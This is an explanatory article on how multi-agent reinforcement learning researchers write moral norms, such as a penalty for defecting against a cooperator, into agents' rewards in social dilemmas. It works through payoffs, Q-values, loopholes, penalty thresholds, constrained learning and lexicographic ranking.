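# Encoding moral norms as intrinsic penalties in multi-agent reinforcement learning

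## Norms, social dilemmas and rewards from within

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives numerical rewards and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. A designer can write a moral norm into the reward, so that an agent loses points whenever it breaks the norm. This penalty is called intrinsic because the agent computes it from a definition the designer has built in, rather than receiving it from the environment.

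In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) penalized agents for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Cooperating and defecting are the two moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most familiar of the games researchers use to test such agents.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts that way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose simultaneously, without communicating, whether to cooperate, which is good for the pair, or defect, which is good for the individual player. The payoffs below come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

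| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 3 points for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better by one point either way, so two players who both reason like this get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

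Leibo and colleagues call the two temptations to defect greed and fear. Greed is the temptation to exploit a cooperator (for a payoff of 4 instead of 3), and fear is the temptation to avoid the payoff of 0 that a cooperator gets when the partner defects. Other social dilemmas contain only one of them. In Chicken, also known as the Volunteer's Dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so anyone who expects the partner to defect should cooperate, and only greed remains. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives both players their highest payoff, so a player defects only out of fear. The definition of a social dilemma also requires that steady cooperation beat taking turns at exploitation. With the payoffs above, each player gets 6 points from two rounds of mutual cooperation, but only 4 from one round as exploiter and one as victim.

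In the iterated game, the same two players meet repeatedly, so a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. The strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate and earn 3 each per round. Against a partner who always defects, a tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round while the partner gets 4, and both get 1 in every later round. If the partner starts cooperating again, tit for tat stops retaliating in the next round.

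### How an agent learns from reward

Tit for tat is a fixed rule, whereas a learning agent starts without one and must work out from its rewards which move to make in each situation.

At the start of a round, the agent observes a state, which is the information it can use to choose an action. In Tennant and colleagues' work, the state is the pair of moves the two players made in the previous round, so there are only four states. The agent then takes an action, here cooperate or defect, receives a reward and enters a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Tit for tat is a policy that depends only on the partner's previous move.

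The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward, but later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that the agent favours immediate rewards when γ is near 0 and future ones when γ is near 1.

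The discount factor γ can determine whether an agent earns more by always cooperating or always defecting against tit for tat. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). An agent that always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating earns more when γ exceeds 1/3. At γ = 0.9, the value that Tennant and colleagues used, the totals are 30 for cooperating and 13 for defecting. A patient agent that cares only about its own reward should therefore cooperate with this partner.

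A learner cannot do that sum in advance, because it does not know its partner's strategy. Q-learning is a method for estimating the answer from experience. For each state s and action a the agent keeps a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the discounted total that will follow if it takes a in s and acts as well as it can thereafter. After each round it corrects the estimate for the move it has just made:

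Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is the highest estimate for any action a′ available in that state. The term in brackets is the error, which is the difference between the move's value as estimated from the latest round and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

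The agent's whole memory is a table of eight numbers, one for each combination of its four states and two actions. Tennant and colleagues started all eight at 0 and set α to 0.01. With the payoffs above, an agent that exploits a cooperator in the first round would raise its estimate for defecting in that state from 0 to 0.04. If it had cooperated instead, its estimate for cooperating would have risen to 0.03. Leibo and colleagues, whose agents move around a grid and see it as an image, used a neural network instead of a table, but the correction follows the same formula.

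An agent that always picked the move with the highest estimate would learn little about the other move. To explore, the agent moves at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the move with the highest estimate. Tennant and colleagues lowered ε steadily from 1 to 0, so their agents played entirely at random at first and stopped making random moves by the end.

### Why selfish learners usually end in mutual defection

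Two patient selfish learners usually don't learn to cooperate, although the sum for tit for tat might suggest they would. The early rounds explain much of the reason. While both agents move at random, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 2.5. The partner's next move doesn't depend on what the agent did before, so future rewards add the same amount to the estimated value of each action, and defection leads by one point in all four states.

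As exploration fades, each agent defects more often. An agent that now tries cooperating meets a defector and gets 0, when defecting would have earned it 1. Cooperating could become the better choice only if the partner reciprocated, and the partner has not learned to do so from its own experience.

Part of the problem is that each agent treats the other as part of the environment. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, call such an agent a naive learner, meaning that it ignores how changes in its own policy lead its partner to change. Its environment also keeps changing, which Wong and colleagues describe as the moving-target problem, in which one agent's best policy changes whenever the other agents' policies change. Against a partner that always plays tit for tat, the best policy stays fixed, and a Q-learner can in principle learn that cooperation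 brings more reward.

Tennant and colleagues ran the two-learner case 100 times, for 10,000 rounds each. Their payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma differ slightly from those above (mutual defection gives each player 2 and the exploited player gets 1), but greed and fear are again worth one point each. The selfish agent learned to always defect against every kind of agent, and two selfish agents never reached mutual cooperation. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, which has greed without fear, two selfish agents ended in mutual cooperation in 21% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, which has fear without greed, they ended in mutual defection in only 36% of runs.

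The bad outcome therefore depends on both the learner and the game, and changing the reward is not the only way to prevent it. Du and colleagues review a family of algorithms that drop the naive assumption. In the first, LOLA, an agent calculates how its partner will update its policy and takes that update into account when choosing its own. The agent learns to reciprocate when the partner makes the move it wants and to punish the partner otherwise. This leads to cooperation even though the agent still seeks only its own payoff. An intrinsic penalty changes the reward but leaves the learning rule alone.

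### Game reward, intrinsic reward and sanctions

An agent's game reward, or extrinsic reward, is the payoff it gets from the game. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own values. In the standard picture of learning, a "critic" in the environment provides rewards. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) pointed out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that an animal's critic is in its head, so they divided the environment into an external part and an internal part that holds the critic. Their formula for updating Q-values adds the intrinsic reward to the extrinsic one before making the correction.

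In one experiment, an agent in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a bell and a toy monkey earned extra reward for changes in light and sound that it had failed to predict. This intrinsic reward was unrelated to morals, and it shrank as the agent's predictions improved, so the agent moved on to something else. The penalty for violating a norm should not shrink with familiarity, and should be as large for the thousandth violation as for the first.

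Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that no hard and fast features separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward signals, which lie along a continuum. The Q-update supports this view in one respect, because once the two rewards are added together, the learner has a single number that does not show whether a lost point came from the moral penalty. The penalty differs from the extrinsic reward in where it comes from and what the designer made it depend on. Some researchers also define the term more narrowly. Du and colleagues use "intrinsic motivation" only for extra rewards that depend on other agents' payoffs, which would exclude a penalty computed from moves alone.

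A sanction, by contrast, comes from another agent. Du and colleagues describe the Classifier Norm Model, in which agents can fire a beam that takes reward away from any player it hits. Each agent learns from the group's past punishments which behaviour the others are likely to disapprove of. A wrongdoer loses reward only if another agent is within range and chooses to fire. An intrinsic penalty applies even if no other agent sees or punishes the act, and it leaves the offender's game payoff unchanged. The two can work together, though, since agents in the Classifier Norm Model also have an inner motive to punish what they expect their group to punish. Tit for tat is also a sanction, but it uses the ordinary moves of the game.

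### Norms on actions and goals about outcomes

Under one common definition, used by Du and colleagues, a norm exists when members of a group share a behaviour and uphold it by sanctioning the same things. By this definition, a single agent with a built-in penalty has a preference that resembles a norm but is not yet one.

The political scientists Crawford and Ostrom defined norms differently in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995). They sorted the statements that structure social life into shared strategies, norms and rules. A shared strategy describes what people do in a given situation. A norm adds that they must, may or must not do it, and a rule adds a punishment for those who disobey. This definition of a norm fits the intrinsic penalty better, since the agent has a "must not" that nobody enforces. On their account, experiments with such agents can show that an individual learns to comply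 with a prohibition chosen by a designer, but not that a group comes to hold a norm.

A norm of this kind applies to an agent's actions, whereas a goal describes an outcome. Tennant and colleagues follow moral philosophy in separating duty-based ethics, which judges an act by whether it conforms to a norm, from consequentialist ethics, which judges it by its results. The two often favor the same move, but for different reasons. The norm "do not defect against a partner who cooperated in the last round" differs in this way from the goal of equal payoffs. If the partner cooperated last time and both players now defect, each gets 1, which meets the goal, but the agent has broken the norm. If instead the agent cooperates and the partner defects, the payoffs are 0 and 4, as unequal as this game allows, but the agent has not broken the norm.

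A designer must give the agent a record of moves to encode the norm, and both players' payoffs to encode the goal.

### From delta parameters to learning agents

Researchers were writing norms into payoffs before the practice was used in machine learning. Crawford and Ostrom added "delta parameters" to a game's payoffs to represent what a player gains by obeying a prescription or loses by breaking it. An external delta comes from other people, for instance as punishment, while an internal delta comes from the player's own guilt or pride. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, subtracting an internal delta larger than 1 from the payoff for every defection makes cooperation the better move whatever the partner does. This analysis assumes that players know the game and can weigh the delta before they act, whereas a reinforcement learner must incur the penalty, usually many times, before its estimates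 reflect it.

Intrinsic rewards in machine learning go back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on curiosity in the early 1990s, which Chentanez and colleagues counted among the closest forerunners of their 2004 playroom agent. Researchers applied intrinsic rewards to social dilemmas later. Leibo and colleagues studied purely selfish agents in 2017, and from about that time others began to give learning agents prosocial rewards, which depend on how the whole group fares. The early examples that Du and colleagues list include a reward proportional to the group's average payoff (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2018) and one that penalises inequality (Hughes and colleagues, 2018).

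A prosocial reward can make cooperation the better choice for an agent. In one such reward, the agent's own payoff has weight 1 − β and the average of both players' payoffs has weight β. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting is worth 4 − 2β. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2β and defecting is worth 1. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases when β is above one half.

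All of these rewards depend on payoffs, so they encode goals about outcomes. Norms about actions had received much less attention. Tennant and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023 and found no study of how pre-defined moral norms affect learning agents in social dilemmas. They built their penalty for defecting against a cooperator to study this.

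## The penalty for defecting against a cooperator, step by step

Tennant and colleagues chose the norm of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating with those who cooperate. They took it from work on human cooperation by the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, and encoded one part of it as a reward with two cases. In each round the agent receives:

- −ξ if it defects now and its partner cooperated in the previous round
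- 0 otherwise

The size of the penalty, written ξ (xi), is 5. This is close to the highest payoff in any of the paper's games and is meant to give a strong signal. The learner with this reward, the penalised agent, is called "Deontological" in the paper, after the philosophers' term for duty-based ethics.

The condition in the first case triggers the penalty. It depends on the partner's last move, which is part of the state, and the agent's current move. A reward that depends only on the current state and action is called a Markov reward. Such a reward suits Q-learning because the agent's table has a separate entry for every combination of state and action that the reward distinguishes.

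The penalised agent receives no game reward. The researchers record the game's payoffs but leave them out of the agent's Q-update, so a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation and a thousand rounds as the victim of a defector both give the agent an intrinsic reward of 0. Because payoffs never compete with the penalty, the experiment isolates the norm's effect, but it cannot show whether the agent would still follow the norm if it also learned from payoffs that favoured defection.

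### The agent's eight estimates

Q-learning moves an agent's estimates towards the optimal Q-values, which are the true discounted total rewards under best play. In most games these values depend on the partner's strategy. Here two observations are enough to calculate them.

No reward in the definition is above 0, so no total can be above 0. And an agent that always cooperates never meets the trigger, so its total is exactly 0 whatever its partner does. The best total the agent can get from any state s, written V\*(s), is therefore 0. The optimal Q-value of a move is its immediate reward plus the discounted best total from the next state s′:

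Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV\*(s′) = r(s, a) + 0.9 × 0 = r(s, a)

Each optimal Q-value is just the immediate reward, which gives this table.

| Last round | Q\* for cooperating | Q\* for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0 | −5 |
| Partner cooperated, agent defected | 0 | −5 |
| Partner defected, agent cooperated | 0 | 0 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Cooperating scores 5 points more than defecting after the partner has cooperated, but the two moves score the same after the partner has defected. The rule therefore forbids exploiting a cooperator and allows either reply to a defector.

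Several things that matter to a selfish learner do not affect these values. The discount factor makes no difference because it multiplies zero. The partner's strategy makes no difference either. The correct values stay at −5 and 0 however often the partner changes policy, so this agent avoids the moving-target problem. The matching rows show that the agent's own last move is also irrelevant. Any positive ξ would give the same preferences, since nothing competes with the penalty. In a later version of the experiment, reported in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) reduced the state to the partner's last move and let agents choose their partners. The penalised agents learned to pick antisocial partners, with whom they could not break the norm.

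All eight estimates start at 0. Six of them stay there because 0 is already their correct value, so every correction to them is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. Only the two estimates for defecting after cooperation change. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first violation in a state lowers that state's estimate for defecting from 0 to −0.05. After n violations in that state, the estimate is −5(1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is −3.17 after 100 violations and −4.97 after 500.

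The agent's choice changes long before its estimate settles. A single violation lowers the estimated value of defection below that of cooperation in that state, and from then on the agent defects there only when exploring. However, its exploration rate falls steadily from 1 to 0, so about half of its 10,000 moves are random, and about half of those are defections. Against a partner that always cooperates, it would break the norm about 2,500 times during training. A constraint that ruled out the forbidden move would have prevented all of these violations, whereas the penalty only ensures that the agent has stopped by the end.

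### The kindness agent

Tennant and colleagues built a second norm-based learner, Virtue-kindness. It receives +5 whenever it cooperates, whatever its partner did before, and 0 whenever it defects.

An agent that always cooperates under this reward collects 5 in every round, for a discounted total of 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. If it defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gets 0 now and 0.9 × 50 = 45 afterwards. The optimal Q-values are therefore 50 for cooperating and 45 for defecting in all four states, so the kindness agent should cooperate with everyone, including a partner that defects in every round.

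The kindness agent's bonus for cooperating is equivalent to a penalty for every defection. Subtracting 5 from its reward in every round would leave it with 0 for cooperating and −5 for defecting. Every total would fall by 50 points and the optimal Q-values would become 0 and −5, but the agent's preferences would not change. Although one norm-based agent is rewarded for good conduct and the other is penalized for bad conduct, they therefore differ only in what triggers the penalty.

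Tennant and colleagues base the conditional cooperation reward on an external norm that comes from society, and the kindness reward on an internal virtue. The formulas don't reflect this distinction, since the designer writes both rewards and each agent computes its own.

### Two learners in three games

The main experiment paired six types of learner with one another in every combination. One was the selfish agent, two were the norm-based agents, and the other three sought a high total payoff, equal payoffs, or a mixture of equality and kindness. Both players in a pair learned at the same time. Each run began from a random state, and the researchers recorded the players' moves at the end, when random exploration had stopped.

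The table shows how the norm-based agents fared. The payoffs are in the order both cooperate, cooperate alone, defect alone, both defect.

| Game | Payoffs | Two norm-based agents both cooperate | Selfish agent exploits a norm-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 100% of runs | 100% of runs |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4, 2, 5, 1 | 100% of runs | 56–57% of runs |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 100% of runs | at most 43% of runs |

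Neither norm-based agent ended up exploiting anyone in any of the games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two norm-based agents playing each other earned a combined 6 points per round. When a selfish agent exploited a norm-based one, the pair earned 5, and the norm-based agent got only 1 of those points. The norm-based agents did as well as the agent that sought a high total payoff on total payoff, equality and the payoff of the worse-off player, although their own rewards don't include any payoffs.

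Self-defence does not explain the lower rates of exploitation in the other two games. Against a partner that always cooperates, a selfish agent in the Volunteer's Dilemma earns 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating, so a fully trained one should always defect. In the Stag Hunt, it earns 4 by defecting and 5 by cooperating, so it should never defect. The observed rates are near one half in both games.

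The likely reason is early luck. While the partner is still moving at random, each move earns 3 points on average in both games, so which estimate gets ahead first is a matter of chance. The agent then plays the leading move more often, and that move's estimate rises faster. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns one point more on average from the start.

### The tie after a defection

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the penalised agent cooperated with the selfish agent in every run, even though the selfish agent always defected. The Q-values predict this cooperation for the kindness agent, but they don't predict either move for the penalised agent, because both of its moves are worth 0 after a defection.

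The penalised agent's reply to a defection therefore depends on how the program chooses between two equal estimates. The paper describes agents as playing "greedily" when they are not exploring, but does not specify how ties are broken. If the program always took the first action on its list, the penalised agent would make the same final move in all 100 runs. If it chose at random, the agent would defect in about half of them.

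The penalised agent never defected, which is consistent with a program that breaks such ties in favour of cooperation. The 100% exploitation rate is therefore partly due to the program. The norm alone would leave the agent indifferent between resisting exploitation and accepting it.

How the tie is broken matters a good deal to a selfish partner. Suppose both players have just cooperated, and the partner is deciding whether to always cooperate or always defect from now on. With this study's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the partner's discounted totals are as follows.

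| Penalised agent's reply to a defection | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 40 |
| Tosses a coin | 30 | 31 |
| Always defects | 30 | 22 |

The partner scores 10 points more by defecting than by cooperating if the agent always forgives, and 8 points less if it always retaliates. If the agent decides by coin toss, defecting still leaves the partner slightly ahead. All three replies give the penalised agent a total of 0, so its reward gives it no reason to learn to always retaliate, the only reply of the three that would deter a patient partner.

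The tie also affects play between two penalised agents. If both have just defected, neither incurs a penalty for defecting again. With coin tosses, they return to mutual cooperation in fewer than three rounds on average and then stay there, because each would now be penalised for defecting against a cooperator. If the program instead resolved ties in favour of defection, the same two agents would defect forever without penalty, because the norm can only protect cooperation that already exists.

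Two language models showed a similar split. A model card (the description that accompanies a trained model) on FriendliAI's website compares them after the same training, which added a penalty for defecting against a cooperator to the game reward. After a partner defected, one model never cooperated and the other always did. Because the models also received game payoffs, cooperating and defecting in reply were not exactly tied in reward, and a single comparison on a vendor's page is thin evidence. But the result fits the arithmetic, since the same penalty is compatible with both strict retaliation and no retaliation.

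### Play against tit for tat

The penalty for defecting depends on the partner's move in the previous round, but whether the defection exploits the partner depends on the partner's move in the current round. Tit for tat retaliates exactly once for each defection, so its moves can change from one round to the next. Against a partner like this, an agent can be penalized for a defection that exploits no one, or exploit its partner without being penalized.

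Suppose an agent and a tit-for-tat partner have just cooperated. The next table shows what happens from that point if the agent alternates between defecting and cooperating, and if it always defects. C stands for cooperate and D for defect, with the agent's move listed first.

| Round | Alternating agent, partner | Penalty | Always-defecting agent, partner | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | −5 | D, C | −5 |
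| 2 | C, D | 0 | D, D | −5 |
| 3 | D, C | 0 | D, D | 0 |
| 4 | C, D | 0 | D, D | 0 |
| 5 | D, C | 0 | D, D | 0 |

The alternating agent is penalized for its first defection. In round 2 it cooperates while its partner retaliates. In round 3 it defects again, and its partner cooperates, copying the agent's move in round 2. The agent is exploiting a cooperator, but it incurs no penalty because the partner's previous move was a defection. The same thing happens in rounds 5, 7 and so on, so the agent can exploit its partner in every other round while incurring only one penalty of 5.

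The always-defecting agent exploits its partner only in round 1 but is penalized in both rounds 1 and 2. In round 2 the partner is already retaliating, so the agent's defection doesn't exploit it, but the penalty still applies because the partner's last move was cooperation. The total discounted penalty is 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, almost double that of the alternating agent, which exploits its partner indefinitely.

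There is still a reason to base the penalty on the partner's last move. The players move simultaneously, so an agent can observe its partner's last move before acting but not its current one, and a penalty based on the last move lets it tell in advance whether defecting would break the norm. A penalty based on the current move would match the actual exploitation, penalizing the alternating agent in rounds 1, 3 and 5 and the always-defecting agent only in round 1. But the Q-value of defecting would then be −5 multiplied by the probability that the partner cooperates in that round, and an agent that defected because it expected its partner to defect could be penalized for a wrong prediction.

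The alternating agent's defections could also be defended. From round 2 onwards, it copies its partner's previous move, so it too is playing tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players that fall out of step take turns exploiting each other like this, and either one's defections can be described as retaliation. This agent differs in that it defected first, in round 1, but the state holds only the previous round, so by round 3 it no longer includes that defection. The trigger therefore treats a repeat offender and a retaliating victim in the same way. Any norm that separates justified from unjustified defection would need a longer memory.

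### Half of reciprocity

Reciprocity means returning cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection. Tit for tat does both, but the penalty enforces only the return of cooperation.

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) builds agents that reciprocate well by being nice (they begin by cooperating), provokable (they try to avoid exploitation) and forgiving (they try to return to mutual cooperation). The penalty makes an agent partly nice, because it keeps the agent from being the first to break off cooperation but doesn't require it to offer cooperation first. It also makes the agent partly forgiving, because the agent must stop retaliating as soon as its partner has cooperated once, but it does nothing to make the agent provokable.

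Whether that is a fault depends on what conditional cooperation requires. On a permissive reading, an agent may defect against a partner who defects, and continuing to cooperate is generous but not required. The penalty fits this reading because it treats the two moves equally. On a stricter reading, the norm requires a response to defectors, because cooperation would not last in a group where nobody responded, and the penalty encodes only part of the norm.

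To enforce the stricter norm, a designer could add a penalty of 5 for cooperating after the partner has defected. An agent that always copied its partner's last move would never incur either penalty, so the best possible total would again be 0, and every departure from copying would have a Q-value of −5. No ties would remain, so tit for tat would be the only optimal policy. Tennant and colleagues left norms of this kind for later work, saying it "remains to be seen" what agents do if their norm is to punish defectors by defecting.

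The addition would have its own drawback. If one of two such agents defected by accident, they would fall into the alternating pattern from the tit-for-tat table, and neither would have a reason to end it. To restore mutual cooperation, one agent would have to cooperate just after its partner defected, which would now carry a 5-point penalty. Neither agent's reward includes the higher game payoffs that mutual cooperation would bring.

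## How large the penalty is and what it is added to

An agent that learns only from the penalty keeps the norm but has no incentive to play the game well. A designer who wants both can add the penalty to the game reward. The size of ξ then determines whether the agent keeps the norm, although it makes no difference to the best policy when the agent learns only from the penalty.

### The threshold

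*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested both designs on language models, with a penalty ξ of 3 for breaking the norm. One design gave the model only this penalty, while the other also gave it its game payoff in every round. The payoffs were the same as in Leibo and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so exploiting a cooperator earned 4 and cooperating with one earned 3.

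If the partner always cooperates, the agent's current move doesn't affect the partner's later moves, so the agent can choose by comparing only this round's rewards.

| Design | Cooperate | Defect | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone, ξ = 3 | 0 | −3 | Cooperate |
| Payoff minus penalty, ξ = 3 | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Cooperate |
| Payoffs ten times larger, penalty alone, ξ = 3 | 0 | −3 | Cooperate |
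| Payoffs ten times larger, payoff minus penalty, ξ = 3 | 30 | 40 − 3 = 37 | Defect |

When the penalty is added to the payoffs, an agent that defects gains 1 point from the game and loses ξ, so ξ, like Crawford and Ostrom's internal delta, must exceed 1 to deter defection. Multiplying the payoffs by ten changes only the units and leaves the dilemma the same, but defecting then gains 10 points, so an agent facing a penalty of 3 does best to exploit its partner in every round and take the penalty each time.

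The threshold of 1 holds against any partner whose moves don't depend on the agent's, because defecting gains one point whether the partner cooperates or defects. The threshold can change when the partner responds to the agent's moves. Against tit for tat, a patient agent (γ = 0.9) already does better by cooperating and needs no penalty. If a partner became more cooperative after being exploited, a violation would also bring later gains, and ξ would have to outweigh those too.

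Adding the payoffs helps by breaking the tie that the penalty alone leaves after an opponent defects. Against an opponent that always defects, an agent that also receives payoffs earns 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so it has a reason to defend itself, which the norm permits.

### Price and norm

An agent that accepts a 3-point penalty to gain 10 points is treating the penalty as a price. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defined a price as a payment for doing something permitted and a sanction as a detriment imposed for doing something forbidden. His sanctions are legal penalties, not punishments by other players in a game. Cooter argued that the choice between prices and sanctions should depend on what officials know. If they can measure the harm an act does but not how much of it people should do, they should charge for the harm and let people decide.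 If they know which conduct is right but cannot measure the harm, they should set a standard and back it with a sanction. The cost to the offender then jumps at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct, so most people comply even if officials have set the sanction somewhat too high or too low.

Conditional cooperation fits Cooter's case for a sanction, since the designer knows that exploiting a cooperator is wrong but has no estimate of the harm. The learner, however, subtracts ξ in the same way whether it is meant as a sanction or a price. ξ works as a sanction if it exceeds every gain the agent will face, and as a price otherwise. Suppose the gain from defecting is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and the agent can see it before moving. With ξ = 3, the agent defects whenever the gain is 4 or more, which is seven rounds in ten on average.

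In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied how a small fine affected late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. When parents were late, a teacher had to stay behind with the children. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted the late parents. From the fifth week, six of the centres charged 10 shekels (a little under three dollars) per child for a delay of more than ten minutes, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The other four charged no fine. Lateness at the six centres rose over the following weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level, with no such change at the other four. The six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed high.

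Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt bound not to impose on the teachers until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Or they may have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen if they came late. Both explanations depend on expectations that the parents already held, and a Q-learner whose estimates all start at 0 has none. A penalty of 0.5 cannot make it defect more than it would with no penalty, and if the designer removes a penalty that was large enough to make it cooperate, defecting is again its best move against a constant cooperator. The study therefore supports only one part of the objection to added penalties, that an agent may still defect when the penalty is smaller than its gain from defecting.

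A philosophical version of the objection starts from the fact that rewards come in degrees, whereas an act is either right or wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, conclude that a reward can represent how good or bad an act is, or a reason for or against it, but not its rightness. In their account, a move is morally right if it belongs to the policy that maximises the moral reward. A reward made up only of the penalty works as a prohibition under this test, because every policy that maximises that reward avoids exploiting cooperators. A sum of payoffs and penalties is harder to defend. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise an earlier Pac-Man agent whose learned rewards blended game points with moral penalties, because such a blend belongs neither to morality nor to self-interest and gives no basis for calling any behaviour moral. The summed reward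 is the agent's only standard, and by that standard an agent that collects 37 points for exploiting its partner has acted in the best way.

### Raising the penalty until the violations stop

One technical reply replaces the charge with a limit. In a constrained decision process, of which Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is a standard treatment, the agent seeks the highest total game reward among the policies whose expected violations stay within a limit d. A common way to solve the problem turns the limit back into a penalty, but one that adjusts itself. The learner subtracts a multiplier λ for each violation and updates it as it goes:

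λ ← max(0, λ + η [violations − d])

Here η sets the size of each adjustment. Suppose the limit is zero, η is 0.1, λ is updated after every round and the partner always cooperates. While λ is below 1, defecting is the better move, and each defection raises λ by 0.1. After 11 violations λ is 1.1 and cooperating is the better move, although the agent's estimates take more rounds to reflect this. With payoffs ten times larger, λ passes the new threshold of 10 after 101 violations. The designer needs to count violations and set a limit, but does not need to know the payoffs or the partner's strategy.

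The method finds the right penalty only by letting the agent break the norm, so it offers no protection during training. The limit on violations is also hard to set. If it is zero, λ can never decrease, because the count of violations cannot fall below zero, and every exploratory defection raises λ. If it is one round in twenty, λ hovers around 1, where the two moves are worth the same, and the best policy defects at random in one round out of twenty. A Q-learner that always takes the move with the higher estimate cannot settle on this mixture and tends to switch between the two moves as λ crosses 1. Even a learner that could settle on it would still exploit its partner at a fixed rate, which the norm does not allow. If the partner is learning too, the gain from defecting keeps changing, and λ has to change with it.

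### Ranking the norm above the payoff

Another approach is to rank the two rewards instead of adding them. In a lexicographic ordering, the agent compares moves by the norm first and uses the payoffs only to break ties. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used a version called thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. The agent keeps one table of Q-values for violations and another for the game. In each state, it finds the moves with the best value in the violation table, then picks the one among them with the best value in the game table.

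After a partner has cooperated, the violation table holds 0 for cooperating and −ξ for defecting, so the agent cooperates whatever the payoffs. After a partner has defected, both entries are 0, so the agent chooses by the game table. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies keep the norm, because doubling it doubles every policy's total for violations and leaves the policies in the same order. The proof does not apply to a weighted sum with a fixed weight, where doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the weight.

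The method needs separate signals for the norm and the game, and a learning algorithm that keeps them apart. Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games on a small Pac-Man board where eating a ghost earned points but broke the norm. A theorem prover decided which moves were violations. Over 1,000 test games, an ordinary Q-learner ate an average of 0.851 ghosts per game and the lexicographic agent ate 0.142. An agent trained on a weighted sum learned the same policy as the lexicographic agent and ate ghosts at the same rate. When a monitor also blocked forbidden moves during play, the average for both fell to 0.001, so nearly all the remaining violations had been avoidable. The ranking guarantees that the best policy complies, but it does not constrain each move as the monitor did, so a trained agent that falls short of the best policy can still break the norm.

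In the Prisoner's Dilemma, permitted moves tie because their entries start at exactly 0 and stay there. In larger problems, the agent has to estimate the chance of later violations, and its estimates for two equally safe moves will seldom be identical. The agent may then choose between them based on noise and ignore a large difference in payoff.

Knoks and Slavkovik also object to ranking moral considerations in one fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. With a single norm, always ranking that norm above payoff implies that an agent should give up a payoff of any size to avoid a slightly higher chance of exploiting someone.

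### Computing a weight that is large enough

A designer can still make an ordinary learner put the norm first by working out in advance how heavy the penalty must be. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar call this step ethical embedding in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021). They multiply an ethical reward by a weight w and add it to the individual reward, which corresponds to the game reward here. The ethical reward has a negative part for breaking norms and a positive part for praiseworthy acts.

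They proved that a sufficient weight w exists whenever at least one policy maximizes both parts of the ethical reward. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and as w rises, each one that falls short ethically scores worse relative to the policies that fully meet the ethical objective, so beyond some finite weight they all score lower. To find such a weight, their algorithm collects the policies that are best for some value of w, picks out those that fully meet the ethical objective, and solves for the values of w at which these score higher than all the others.

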